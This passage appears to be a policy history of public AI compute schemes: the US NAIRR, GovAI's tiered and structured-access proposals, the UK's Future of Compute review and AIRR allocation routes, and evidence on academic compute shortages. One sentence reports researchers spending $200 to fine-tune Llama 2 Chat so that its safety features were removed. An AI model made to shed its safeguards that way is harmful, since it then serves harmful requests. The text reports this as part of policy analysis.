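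The economic argument was that studying a model costs very little compared with making one. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably required less than $100 of compute. They assumed up to 10,000 prompts and as many replies, each about 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Those 400,000 tokens would have cost $24 at OpenAI's price of $0.06 per thousand. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $4.6 million, and the estimate for PaLM, a Google language model released in 2022, was $9 million to $17 million. They also calculated that $9.5 million, about the cost of training DeepMind's Gopher model, would pay for five such studies by each of some 19,000 American doctoral students in AI.

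The number of prompts is a guess, but a study with ten times as many prompts and replies, each ten times as long, would still cost only $2,400. The choice of example matters more, because studying only a model's answers is among the cheapest kinds of AI research, whereas finding out how training data affects bias may require training many models. The estimate also covers only OpenAI's fees, which the company could change at any time. The comparison is therefore good evidence that public money can buy a lot of scrutiny of existing models, but it doesn't show that academics can do without large amounts of compute.

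Anthropic asked for both in its comment to the task force, which appears in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), a collection of public responses to the interim report. The company cited GovAI's $100 figure and said the NAIRR could support thousands of researchers in work of this kind. It also proposed setting aside about 30 percent of the NAIRR's capacity for academics who wanted to build industry-scale systems, because companies tightly controlled access to their own.

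### What an interface leaves out

A researcher who uses an API can do only what the developer allows. In the simplest case, she sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or training data. She may not know whether the developer changed the model between experiments, which makes her results hard to reproduce. Anderljung and colleagues accept that a downloaded model gives researchers more freedom, but argue that developers can narrow the gap. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3 through its API for $120 per million tokens, and a developer can let outsiders analyse a model's inner workings remotely without sharing the weights. Such access would remove much of the advantage that Brundage and colleagues saw in local copies, but only if developers agreed to provide it.

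Protection against misuse can also hinder research. Anderljung and colleagues suggested easy access to most models, an application process for those with high potential for misuse, and monitoring for suspicious activity, such as the generation of large amounts of political content. A researcher measuring how well a model writes propaganda would need to generate such content and would therefore need permission in advance. Either the NAIRR or the company would then decide which awkward questions academics could ask.

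Anderljung and colleagues expected that getting access to the models would be the hardest part. The NAIRR could expect people who trained models on its machines to share them through the platform, and the government could require access to some of its own high-stakes models. Private companies would have to volunteer theirs, which they might do to win public trust, to learn about flaws or because the NAIRR paid them. Strong cybersecurity might ease their concerns about intellectual property.

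These incentives work best on companies that expect their models to do well under outside scrutiny. A developer that suspects serious faults in its model has the most to lose from opening it up, so a voluntary platform would probably be least useful where scrutiny matters most. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the NAIRR could start with academics' models and bring in industry later. That is a sensible way to build the platform, but the commercial models that Brundage and colleagues most wanted outsiders to check would come last.

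The NAIRR Task Force did not include such a platform in its final plan, which treats models mainly as items for researchers to download or share through a catalogue. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with $9 million from NSF, now provides something close to it. Researchers can use it to run experiments on the inner workings of large models hosted on shared machines. This gives them deeper access than a normal commercial API, but only to models whose developers have already published the weights. The NAIRR pilot, which began in January 2024, has also offered academics some donated access to companies' models. Neither programme can make a company open a closed model.

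### Stricter rules for larger grants

When the task force asked for comments on its interim report, two of the three GovAI researchers repeated the case for structured access in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022). They approved of the interim report's protections for sensitive data but thought it paid too little attention to the risks of the AI systems people would build. They also recommended tiered access, in which larger grants of compute carry stricter review and safety requirements. Ho and colleagues had already proposed tiers for access to sensitive data.

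For a small grant, a researcher might only have to describe the project and sign a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would spot-check whether people used the compute as they had said. Projects with the largest grants would go through an extended review and need policies for publishing and using the model. They might also have to follow the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was then writing.

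The NAIRR could require these large projects to undergo an external audit or a "red team" exercise, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Another possibility was to give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them a bounty for each flaw they found. Makers of especially capable models could offer them through an API with filters and monitoring.

Heim and Anderljung suggested, as a starting point, basing the tiers' thresholds on a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of leading AI systems, but they did not say where each tier should begin. This compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Developers often report the figure for the final run, although it leaves out earlier experiments and so understates the total compute used in development. The thresholds would differ between fields because a leading protein-folding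 model needs much less compute than a leading language model.

If the top tier had started at a tenth of a leading run, it would have included all of the 40 GPT-3-sized projects a year that the task force later considered, since training GPT-3 cost between a quarter and a half as much as training PaLM on the estimates above. A typical user with 1,000 node-hours would have had 1/625 as much compute as one of those projects, or less than a thousandth of a leading run. The burden would have been fairly light for a safety rule, with audits for a few dozen teams and a short form and code of conduct for tens of thousands of people.

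However, a threshold of this kind rises as leading models use more compute. Heim and Anderljung reported that the compute used to train these models had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, a project as large as today's leading run would fall below a one-tenth threshold in about 20 months, though the model would be no less capable. This is reasonable if a model is dangerous mainly while it is ahead of all others, since by then a malicious person could probably find a better one elsewhere, but it is a mistake if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations has the opposite fault, because it covers more and more ordinary projects as compute gets cheaper.

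Any such rule also needs a common measure of compute across the NAIRR's many kinds of machines. In a comment that OSTP and NSF also published, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley and two co-authors proposed one, which they called "compute accounting" by analogy with financial accounting. The NAIRR would estimate each project's use in FLOP, ask for more documentation as the total grew, and audit the largest projects.

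The same records, combined with demographic information about users, would show how much compute was reaching researchers from under-served communities. This is one of the few proposals in which access and oversight need the same information. A government must know who received how much compute both to show that it has shared it fairly and to find the projects that most need a safety review.

### Compute as a measure of risk

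Tiered access is based on the assumption that projects with more compute are riskier. Heim and Anderljung argue that AI models tend to perform better when trained with more compute, and that more capable models have more uses, both good and bad. They also argue that other ways of judging risk are worse. Researchers have no agreed measure of the quality of training data, and an applicant's stated purpose is a poor guide because people can put a system to other uses. They give the example of a drug-discovery tool that could be repurposed to design toxic substances. Compute is also useful to a funding body because applicants have to estimate it before they train anything.

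The link between compute and performance is strong on average but less reliable for particular abilities. In their survey *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain that "scaling laws" predict how well a model will do at its training task, such as guessing the next word, but not always when it will gain a specific ability. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance every year, so any compute threshold needs regular revision.

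Small specialised models are a more serious difficulty. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did better than humans at its task after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. The drug-discovery example supports the claim that a project's purpose is a poor guide to its risks, but it also involves the kind of specialised system that might need too little compute to trigger a review. Separate thresholds for each field would help, but only if the dangerous fields are known in advance.

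People can also make an existing model more dangerous at very low cost. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used $200 and one GPU to fine-tune Llama 2 Chat, a language model whose weights Meta had published, and remove its safety features. Afterwards, the model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. A $1,000 NAIRR start-up grant would more than pay for this, and under tiered access it would carry almost no safety duties. But stricter review of small academic grants would prevent very little of this misuse, because anyone else with $200 could do the same.

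Compute is a good way to choose the few projects that deserve an expensive review, but it is much weaker evidence that the others are safe. Heim and Anderljung accept that the NAIRR should consider other measures, such as stricter rules for AI in health care or biometric identification. In its comment to the task force, the AI company Hugging Face proposed close monitoring or restricted access for models and datasets created with the intent to harm, without tying this to size.

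### How the final plan compares

The task force did make its review stricter as requests grew, so at first sight the final plan looks like the GovAI proposal:

| | Heim and Anderljung | NAIRR Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Small grants | Project description, code of conduct, spot checks | Short form and eligibility check |
| Large grants | Extended review, with audits or adversarial testing | Expert panel judges the proposal, its funding and the compute it needs |
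| Measure of size | Operations, as a fraction of leading training runs | Credits based on the cost of computing time and storage |
| Release of models | Agreed policy, with monitored API access where appropriate | Freely available by default once mature and documented |

A merit panel is meant to give scarce computing power to the researchers who will use it best, so an excellent proposal for a hazardous model could rank highly. The plan had separate criteria for privacy and civil rights, but they were no stricter for larger requests.

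The option to buy extra compute would also matter more under tiered access. It is harmless when compute is allocated on merit, since the buyer covers the cost, but researchers could use it to avoid a safety review unless purchased compute also counted towards the review threshold.

The task force did accept that greater risk calls for closer checks, since it wanted tougher acceptance criteria for datasets and other resources likely to be used where privacy or civil rights were a particular concern. It could have applied the same principle to large training runs with little extra administration, because it already planned quarterly panels for large requests. Anthropic had asked for such checks too, as an "enhanced review" of the likely social effects of compute-intensive projects. But the panels would have needed people who could judge such risks, and Heim and Anderljung did not estimate what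 the audits would cost or say who would pay for them.

A fair objection to tiered access is that it would have put duties on academics that companies with much larger models did not face in 2022. These duties might even have pushed some researchers towards industry, which the NAIRR was supposed to prevent. Heim and Anderljung hoped the NAIRR would set a standard for others, but companies had no obligation to follow it.

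### Allocation as a form of governance

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim, Haydn Belfield and 16 co-authors, among them Anderljung and Brundage, included public compute in a general paper on compute governance. Five of the 19 worked at OpenAI, and the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it. They start from the premise that AI chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, because large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can keep people out, their computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies control the key steps in making the chips.

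Sastry and colleagues say that governments can use compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means tracking and assessing who is developing and using advanced AI, for example by requiring reports on very large training runs. Allocation means influencing who builds which systems and when, and they give the NAIRR as a leading example. Enforcement means making people follow the rules, for example by cutting off the supply of chips to those who break them.

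On this view, giving people compute is a way to govern AI, an idea that is most convincing when a government chooses which work to support. Sastry and colleagues suggest that targeted grants may achieve more than broad ones. They favour "differential technological development", which means advancing technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it. Giving a university compute to build better cyber defences or test commercial models widens access and probably makes the public safer. Brundage and colleagues' 2020 argument also fits this view.

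But the NAIRR was mostly for open-ended research, and for that purpose the new scheme gives the conflict between access and oversight a new name and largely leaves it unresolved. Sastry and colleagues count very different policies as allocation, including compute for academics and poorer countries, export controls against rivals, limits on the whole field's pace, and a joint international project. These can work against each other, because a government that helps more groups train large models has more groups to watch. One argument they give for a joint project is that AI development may be easier to keep safe when it happens in fewer places.

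Using compute allocation to steer research requires officials to know in advance which projects will do good, which is why Sastry and colleagues themselves call allocation a blunt tool. Ho and colleagues had wanted to avoid such official steering.

Sastry and colleagues expect the great majority of academics to use subsidised compute well. But they note that poorly supervised science funding has supported unjustifiably risky research in other fields, and they conclude that public compute needs oversight too. They also want to exempt small-scale computing from compute governance. They discuss a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which they estimate would cost at least $100 million on a commercial cloud, and they say no university lab would work at that scale. That sum would have been more than a quarter of the $375 million a year that the NAIRR was to spend on all its providers.

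Rules written for the largest companies would therefore not have covered any likely NAIRR project, and any oversight would have had to come from the terms of the grant. A government is in an unusually strong position here because it can see who is using its machines and how much, and it can end a grant without passing a new law. But only people who need the subsidy have to accept its terms. The companies that train the largest models buy their own compute, so even a well-designed system of tiers on the NAIRR would not have applied to them.

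## The UK Future of Compute review and the AI Research Resource

Six weeks after the NAIRR Task Force published its plan, an expert panel advised the British government to build a similar facility, the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Two of the governance researchers who had written to the Americans had also written to this panel, making much the same requests. The panel's report has one paragraph on the risks of powerful AI. The government adopted the AIRR proposal within weeks, tripled its budget before the end of 2023 and gave its own AI safety researchers priority on the machines. The AIRR ended up with more than twice as many chips as the panel had asked for, but the rules for using them contain very little of what the governance researchers wanted.

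### A shortage of machines

The UK government opened the review in June 2022, and the panel reported on 6 March 2023 in the *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*. The chair, Zoubin Ghahramani, was a professor at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google. The other four members came from the trade association techUK, the consultancy Accenture, and the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford. The government asked the panel what computing power the country would need over the next decade, which cost-effective measures would get it to researchers and industry, and how it could help make Britain a "Science Superpower".

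The review's brief was much wider than the NAIRR's, covering weather forecasting, jet-engine simulation and ordinary cloud services as well as AI. This partly explains why the panel spent so little time on the dangers of AI.

The panel found that Britain had fallen a long way behind in supercomputing. In 2005 it had been level with Japan, and only the United States had more capacity. By November 2022 it ranked tenth, with 1.3 percent of the world's capacity. Its most powerful public machine, ARCHER2, ranked 28th in the world, and the top machine, Frontier in the United States, was 56 times as powerful. Directors of public facilities told the panel that their systems were full or oversubscribed. ARCHER2 had averaged 88 percent use since its launch, and anything over 80 percent is close to the practical maximum because jobs rarely fit together perfectly.

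AI researchers were worse off than most because ARCHER2 runs on general-purpose processors and AI training needs accelerators such as GPUs. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Leonardo, a European machine in Italy, had about 14,000, and Perlmutter, in the United States, had 6,000, although both also served other sciences. Meta was using 21,400 for AI alone.

In one of the panel's examples, researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind used neural networks in 2020 to solve the equations that govern how electrons behave in molecules. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours, which no British public facility could supply. The commercial cloud was too expensive and lacked fast enough links between chips, and the industrial partners could not open their internal systems, so the team used a German supercomputer. British researchers could still use several European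 machines, but after Brexit they had no direct right to use those machines' replacements.

The panel's economic case is weaker than its inventory of machines. It cited three British computing investments with benefits of between 6.5 and 19.5 times their cost, but these ratios came from analyses that had supported the investments. The panel also gives a ratio of 12.1 for Nvidia's Cambridge-1 computer, but the computer's $100 million cost and estimated potential benefits of $825 million over ten years imply a ratio of about 8.

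### What the panel asked for

The panel made ten recommendations. Several dealt with planning, because government departments, research councils and universities each bought their own machines and nobody was responsible for the system as a whole. The panel wanted a ten-year vision in 2023, a detailed roadmap by spring 2024, and a national coordinating body to carry them out. The body would help users find a suitable machine, advise on purchases and survey demand, because the panel had found little reliable data on it. Other recommendations covered skills, energy use, security and cooperation with other countries.

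The most expensive item was an exascale computer, one that performs at least 10^18 operations a second. The panel proposed building it in two phases. The first, to be completed as soon as possible, would supply at least 250 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), more than ten times ARCHER2's power. The second would bring the machine to full size by 2026. Between the phases, scientists would rewrite their software, much of which could not yet run on accelerators. Frontier had cost about $600 million, and suppliers said an exascale machine would take around 18 months to deliver after the government signed a contract.

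For AI, the panel wanted the government to set up the AIRR by summer 2023 with at least 3,000 leading accelerators, along with datasets and skilled staff. It based this number on what British academics already had, what other countries were buying, and what a large training run required. For comparison, it cited two language models from outside the big American companies. French researchers had trained BLOOM on 384 A100s for four months, and a Chinese university group and a start-up had trained GLM-130B on 768 for a little over two. Each run used roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours, which 3,000 such chips could supply in about 16 days. The AIRR could therefore have run several projects of that size a year and kept most of its time for smaller ones. It would not have put academics level with companies, since the panel also mentioned Anthropic's suggestion that the American public sector would need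 around 100,000 top chips to compete with private laboratories.

Under the British panel's plan, any AI researcher in Britain would get some accelerator time for small experiments, and larger projects would compete in frequent calls for proposals. Companies could apply as well as universities. Ho and colleagues had excluded start-ups from their American plan, but the British panel wanted spin-outs and new products as well as papers.

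In the Spring Budget later that month, the government promised to invest "in the region of £900 million" in an exascale computer and the AIRR, subject to the usual business case, according to *UK Exascale comes a big step closer* from EPCC, Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre. The government's later figures suggest that about £800 million of this was for the exascale machine and £100 million for the AIRR. George Freeman, the science minister, was then asked in a parliamentary question which department's budget would supply the money, and when. On 22 March he repeated the promise and said details would follow "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023).

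### One paragraph on risk

In its public call for evidence, the panel asked what dangers the increasingly widespread use of compute posed and how best to mitigate them. Heim and Anderljung (2022) responded in *Future of Compute Review*, GovAI's submission of 5 August. They proposed structured access to powerful models and tiered access to public compute, as they had to the NAIRR Task Force five weeks earlier.

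The British version also widened the range of systems that outsiders might examine. Heim and Anderljung suggested that if the new facility could host models behind an interface, researchers could use it to test the government's own systems, such as one that flags suspected tax fraud. They also raised the possibility of letting researchers or officials experiment on social media companies' recommendation algorithms to find out whether the algorithms increase polarisation. A separate submission from another group of AI governance experts, also called *Future of compute review*, urged the government to manage the risks of AI progress proactively if it wanted the benefits.

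Near the end of its discussion of AI compute, the panel wrote that compute-intensive AI posed "novel risks". It said the government "may wish to consider" how AI research underwent ethics and safety oversight, because that research was increasingly dual-use (useful for harmful as well as beneficial purposes). The government could use its spending on compute to support its existing work on AI assurance and regulation. This might include research into technical ways of monitoring and verifying how people used compute to train and run advanced systems.

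The panel made two other points close to the governance researchers' concerns. It said that AIRR-type facilities should provide a platform on which companies could securely share their models with selected users through structured access. It also noted that academics who depended on industrial partners lost some independence, with "implications for oversight and safety", which is similar to what Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020. But neither point appeared in the ten recommendations, and the panel did not take up tiered access.

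The panel expected owning compute to give Britain influence, and argued that without enough of it the country could not steer advanced AI in line with its values. It did not explain how 3,000 chips in universities would affect what companies with several times as many chose to build. A British language model, which the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, was then proposing, might give the public sector an alternative to foreign products, but would not by itself give Britain influence over other developers' models.

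### The reply

Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wrote *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review* with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Heim and Anderljung of GovAI, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. Its subtitle called the review "a missed opportunity to lead in compute governance". The group supported the AIRR, which several of them had recommended in evidence, but complained that the panel had not addressed how to ensure that people used compute responsibly. They wrote that the review's paragraph on risk was short and came with no practical recommendations.

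This criticism is mostly fair. A suggestion that ministers "may wish to consider" something puts no pressure on anyone to do it, and the panel had detailed proposals from both GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. But Whittlestone and colleagues do not mention that the panel had suggested research on monitoring compute, or that it had endorsed structured access to private models, which is close to one of their own four proposals. The panel could also have replied that ministers had asked it how to get more compute, not how to regulate it.

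The first of the four proposals was tiered access to the AIRR. Users who wanted larger amounts of compute would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or submit their systems to outside review.

The second would apply to companies that bought their own compute. They would have to report any training run above a "very high" threshold to the government, and might later need a licence for it. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested starting with a voluntary pilot among companies that were particularly committed to responsible development, of which they thought there would be several. They quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently written that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. A voluntary scheme would test the forms and the measurements, although the companies of most concern could stay out of it. (The United States introduced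 a compulsory reporting rule seven months later.)

Under the third, a know-your-customer rule, cloud companies would have to check anyone who rented very large amounts of compute for AI. They might check customers against a blacklist or investigate whether the compute would contribute to human rights abuses. The idea came from banking, where governments use know-your-customer rules against money laundering and tax evasion. Such a rule would cover developers who own no chips and might otherwise train a large model without anyone in government knowing.

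Finally, Whittlestone and colleagues wanted the AIRR to give academics computing time and also access to companies' models through an interface, as GovAI had proposed for the NAIRR. They thought model access was a more direct way for academics to scrutinise the most advanced models.

Together, the proposals cover much more than the GovAI advice to the NAIRR, which could bind only people who accepted public compute. The reporting rule and the customer checks would also have applied to the companies that trained the largest models, but would have needed legislation or the companies' agreement.

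### Would most users notice?

Whittlestone and colleagues argued that these measures would not affect most of the economically beneficial uses of compute that the panel had discussed, or even most AI research. They wrote that governance would affect only the development and deployment of large general-purpose models "at leading companies". They gave no threshold figures, so the claim needs testing on particular cases.

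The panel gave the examples of a small company that simulates tidal turbines and another that analyses video of cattle to tell farmers when to sell. Any plausible threshold for "very large" compute would exclude both companies and nearly all of ARCHER2's roughly 4,000 users.

The AIRR's later allocations provide a firmer test of tiered access. In 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, offered about 8 million GPU-hours to research projects, in grants of 50,000 to 1.4 million. If stricter review had begun at 500,000 hours, it would have applied to at most 16 projects, however UKRI divided the budget. Grants of the minimum size would have supported 160 projects, and many smaller users had other routes to access. The claim therefore holds for the number of users but might not hold for the amount of compute, since 16 projects at that threshold would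 have used the whole budget. The governance researchers wanted a rule that covered few people and much of the compute, but the burden would still have been significant for a university whose largest project had to wait for an audit.

Such a threshold would also have caught some of the wrong projects. The Imperial and DeepMind chemistry project used 850,000 GPU-hours, not far below BLOOM's total, to calculate the properties of small molecules. A ranking by size alone would have put it in the same tier as a large language model. Heim and Anderljung had proposed different thresholds for different fields, which could help, but somebody would have to decide which field each project belonged to, and applicants would have a reason to describe their work as chemistry.

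Whittlestone and colleagues hoped that differences in hardware would help with some of this sorting. They quoted the panel's remark that AI needs different compute from more traditional uses, mainly specialised accelerators. But Ghahramani had written in his covering letter that the different kinds of compute were converging, and the panel wanted the exascale machine to use accelerators for simulation as well as for AI. Once a climate scientist and a language-model team use the same chips, an operator has to ask both what they are doing, though the climate scientist might only have to fill in a line on a form.

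The know-your-customer rule is harder to keep narrow. Whittlestone and colleagues expected it to apply to "a handful of customers", and cloud companies already measure use for billing. But a customer could avoid the check by dividing the work between several accounts or companies. To catch this, providers would have to identify smaller customers too, as banks do with everyone who opens an account, and perhaps share information about them. The rule might also cover companies that nobody had in mind, such as Wayve, a British self-driving car start-up that the panel described as working with Microsoft to train models with billions of parameters. Wayve is a large AI customer, but it is not building a general-purpose model.

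The reporting rule fits the claim best. In early 2023 very few organisations worldwide could afford a frontier training run, and no British university was among them. The rule would stay this narrow only if the government kept revising the threshold as compute became cheaper.

The phrase "at leading companies" does not fit their first proposal. The users of the AIRR are academics, public bodies and smaller businesses, so the extra duties of tiered access would fall on them. The Turing Institute's planned language model would almost certainly have been in the top tier. That may well have been sensible, but Whittlestone and colleagues should have said that some public-interest researchers would notice the rules.

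### Bristol, Cambridge and the safety institute

The AIRR was part of the government's turn to AI safety in the second half of 2023. At the AI Safety Summit in early November, the government raised the facility's budget from £100 million to £300 million, according to CIOTechOutlook's *Britain To Funnel 300 Million Pounds in AI Supercomputing* (2023). Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said the money would give British scientists the tools to make the most advanced models safe. In March, the panel had based its case mainly on growth and international standing.

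The money paid for two machines, which a cloud-based system would link so that researchers could use both. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Dawn, which Cambridge built with Intel and Dell. Together they have 6,472 accelerators, more than twice the 3,000 the panel had asked for. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* describes the AIRR as fulfilling the panel's sixth recommendation.

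The government also said the AIRR would increase Britain's AI supercomputing capacity thirtyfold. If its baseline was the panel's figure of just under 1,000 A100s, the number of chips rose six- to sevenfold, so each new chip would have to match four or five A100s. That is possible on some measures, since both the GH200 and the Intel chip were newer, but it is a generous way to count.

The panel had wanted the AIRR by summer 2023, but its machines were late, and Peter Kyle, the Labour science secretary, did not officially open Isambard-AI until July 2025. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*.

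Before either machine was ready for general use, the government had promised its own safety researchers priority access. These researchers belonged to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team that tested advanced models for dangerous abilities. In its second progress report, the taskforce said it had helped the science department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, on which it planned to do safety research that needed more compute. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and kept its priority access. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would use the machines for research on the most advanced models and to advise ministers.

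This is the clearest case in either country of public compute and oversight supporting each other, though neither the panel nor its critics had proposed the arrangement. The panel had wanted the machines for academics and businesses, and Whittlestone and colleagues had wanted conditions on the people who used them. The government instead gave its own examiners priority access. Other researchers wait longer but face no other burden, and the state gains some ability to check companies' claims itself. However, the examiners gain no right to see the companies' models, and their safety research does not limit what other users train.

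### A machine cancelled and revived

In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale project, and it later promised another £500 million for the AIRR. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved both commitments, worth £1.3 billion in total, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The government kept the AIRR's first £300 million.

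Kyle told a parliamentary committee that November that the Edinburgh computer "did not exist in the first place", because the Conservatives had never allocated money to it. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported his "intense frustration" at having to apologise for it. The earlier record gives him some support, since the Budget promise had been subject to a business case and Freeman had been unable to say which department would pay. But the new government could still have chosen to fund the project, so the lack of allocated money only partly explains the cancellation. UKRI, which had hoped to put Britain on the path to exascale by the middle of the decade, insisted in September 2024 that the project was "paused, not cancelled".

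In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, close to the sum it had withdrawn ten months earlier. The *UK Compute Roadmap* followed in July, more than a year after the review panel's deadline. It argued, much as the panel had, that countries able to build and direct large computing facilities would shape the future of AI while others consumed it. By then, the panel's target of a full exascale machine by 2026 could no longer be met.

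Labour soon made larger plans for the AIRR than the ones it had shelved. In January 2025 it announced that it would expand the facility's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and committed an extra £1 billion to this. It then put £36 million into a sixfold increase in computing power at Cambridge by spring 2026, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. The new Cambridge machine appears to be Zenith, which the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists alongside Isambard-AI in place of Dawn. The American chip company AMD has joined the partners.

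In June 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced a £750 million AI supercomputer, separate from the Edinburgh machine, that will join the AIRR in 2030. It will combine several kinds of chip, with £400 million of the budget for specialised ones. According to *UK Sovereign AI*, an account of the announcement from the University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI, the case for the new machine is that British companies had recently lost access to a frontier model overnight because of a decision in another country. Bristol has an interest in more public computers, but the incident is also relevant to Whittlestone and colleagues' fourth proposal. An academic who studies a foreign company's model through an interface could similarly lose access in the middle of an experiment. A model on the AIRR's own machines would be safe from that, even if it were less capable.

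### Who gets the machines now

By 2026 there were five main ways to apply for time on the AIRR's machines:

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Who assesses it | Ethics among the listed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | A member of staff | No |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized businesses | Up to 20,000 | A member of staff | No |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 | Two expert reviewers, then staff | Yes |
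| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Other applicants, then staff | Yes |
| Sovereign AI, for start-ups | Up to 1 million | Sovereign AI, with due diligence | No |

The UK government added a further call, for cloud access, in July 2026.

The smallest grants, made through the Gateway route, are easy to get. A UKRI staff member checks that the project is within the AIRR's scope, that access would add something, and that nobody has raised concerns about its compliance information (UKRI, 2025). Applicants should be able to start within two months. A grant of 10,000 GPU-hours would use less than two hours of Isambard-AI's full capacity. Rapid Access works in the same way for businesses that want to develop a product (UKRI, 2025).

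Applicants for more compute faced more conditions. Researchers who applied for 50,000 hours or more through the Innovator route had to show that they had identified the relevant ethical issues and knew how to manage them. UKRI (2025) also expected them to have used a Gateway grant first. Anyone who had not would spend the first month on trial, and UKRI would release the remaining hours only once the work proved feasible.

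The open access call, the largest for researchers, had a similar ethics criterion alongside three others: fit with the government's priority fields, ambition, and evidence that the applicant had used GPUs before and could not make progress without more. Unusually, UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) required every applicant to assess up to five rival proposals, under rules that kept their scores from affecting their own ranking. UKRI then sorted proposals into three tiers by quality and used a partial lottery to choose among good ones. This is an easy way to find reviewers who understand the science but a poor way to find people who can recognise a dangerous model, because the reviewers are materials scientists, fusion researchers and others who happened to apply at the same time.

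The ethics condition has a single threshold, at 50,000 hours. Applicants requesting 1.4 million hours, 28 times the threshold, answer the same question as those requesting 50,000. The published guidance for these routes does not require outside testing of the finished model or a policy on its release. Heim and Anderljung had suggested both for the largest grants.

To comply with subsidy law, businesses, but not universities, must also pay part of a project's cost themselves, in proportion to the size of the grant. For a small company doing industrial research, the value of the compute can be at most 70 percent of the total cost, so the company must spend at least £30 of its own money for every £70 of free computing. For work closer to the market, the limit is 45 percent, so the company must spend more than the compute is worth.

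The start-up route departs furthest from what Whittlestone and colleagues proposed. Sovereign AI, a government body that invests in British AI companies, can give a start-up as many as 1 million GPU-hours, a hundred times the Gateway limit. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, it judges applicants on their strategic relevance to Britain, growth plans, technical quality and need for compute. Applicants also undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. Its priority fields include next-generation models and dual-use systems, the kinds of work for which the panel thought the government might want to consider safety oversight.

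UKRI and the science department have reserved the right to interrupt running research projects under the open access call to make way for high-priority projects and urgent national requirements. This would let them clear Isambard-AI in an emergency. They do not list a safety concern about the interrupted project itself as a reason.

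## Evidence on whether academics lacked compute

The American and British plans both assumed that a shortage of compute was holding academics back. Studies since 2020 support this for the largest projects, but the evidence for ordinary research is mixed. In the main survey on the question, AI researchers prioritized more staff over more compute.

### Who gained from deep learning

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) asked whether deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had pushed weaker universities out of AI research. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, 10 in AI and 47 in other fields such as software engineering and mobile computing.

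Ahmed and Wahed compare the years before and after 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with results that surprised most of the field. GPUs suddenly became much more important in AI, but little more important in the rest of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed therefore use the 47 other conferences to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. They attribute the difference between that estimate and the actual number to deep learning.

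The table shows the difference in papers per AI conference per year. In the first count, a paper counts once for every group with an author on it. In the second, Ahmed and Wahed divided credit for each paper among its authors and their employers.

| Group | Change, simple count | Change, divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
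| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

A loss of fourteen papers is large for universities ranked 201 to 300, which averaged 20 papers per conference per year across the dataset. Two checks also supported the result. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect on the technology companies when they set the breakthrough in 2009 or analysed two software engineering conferences. The loss for universities ranked 301 to 500 is less certain, because it is not statistically significant under a different university ranking. The companies' estimated gain may also be too high. As Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge, if the companies moved researchers into AI from other fields, their output at the comparison conferences would have fallen.

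None of these figures measures compute. The papers list each author's employer, but the experiments may have run on another organization's machines. Yann LeCun, for example, worked for both New York University and Facebook, so a paper on a model he trained with Facebook's chips would also have added to the university's count. Partnerships between companies and universities account for much of the change. After 2012, companies' joint papers with universities rose by about 41 per conference per year, while the papers companies wrote alone rose by only eight. Most of the joint papers involved a top-50 university. Those universities may have gained because companies lent them compute, or because companies wanted to work with their scientists.

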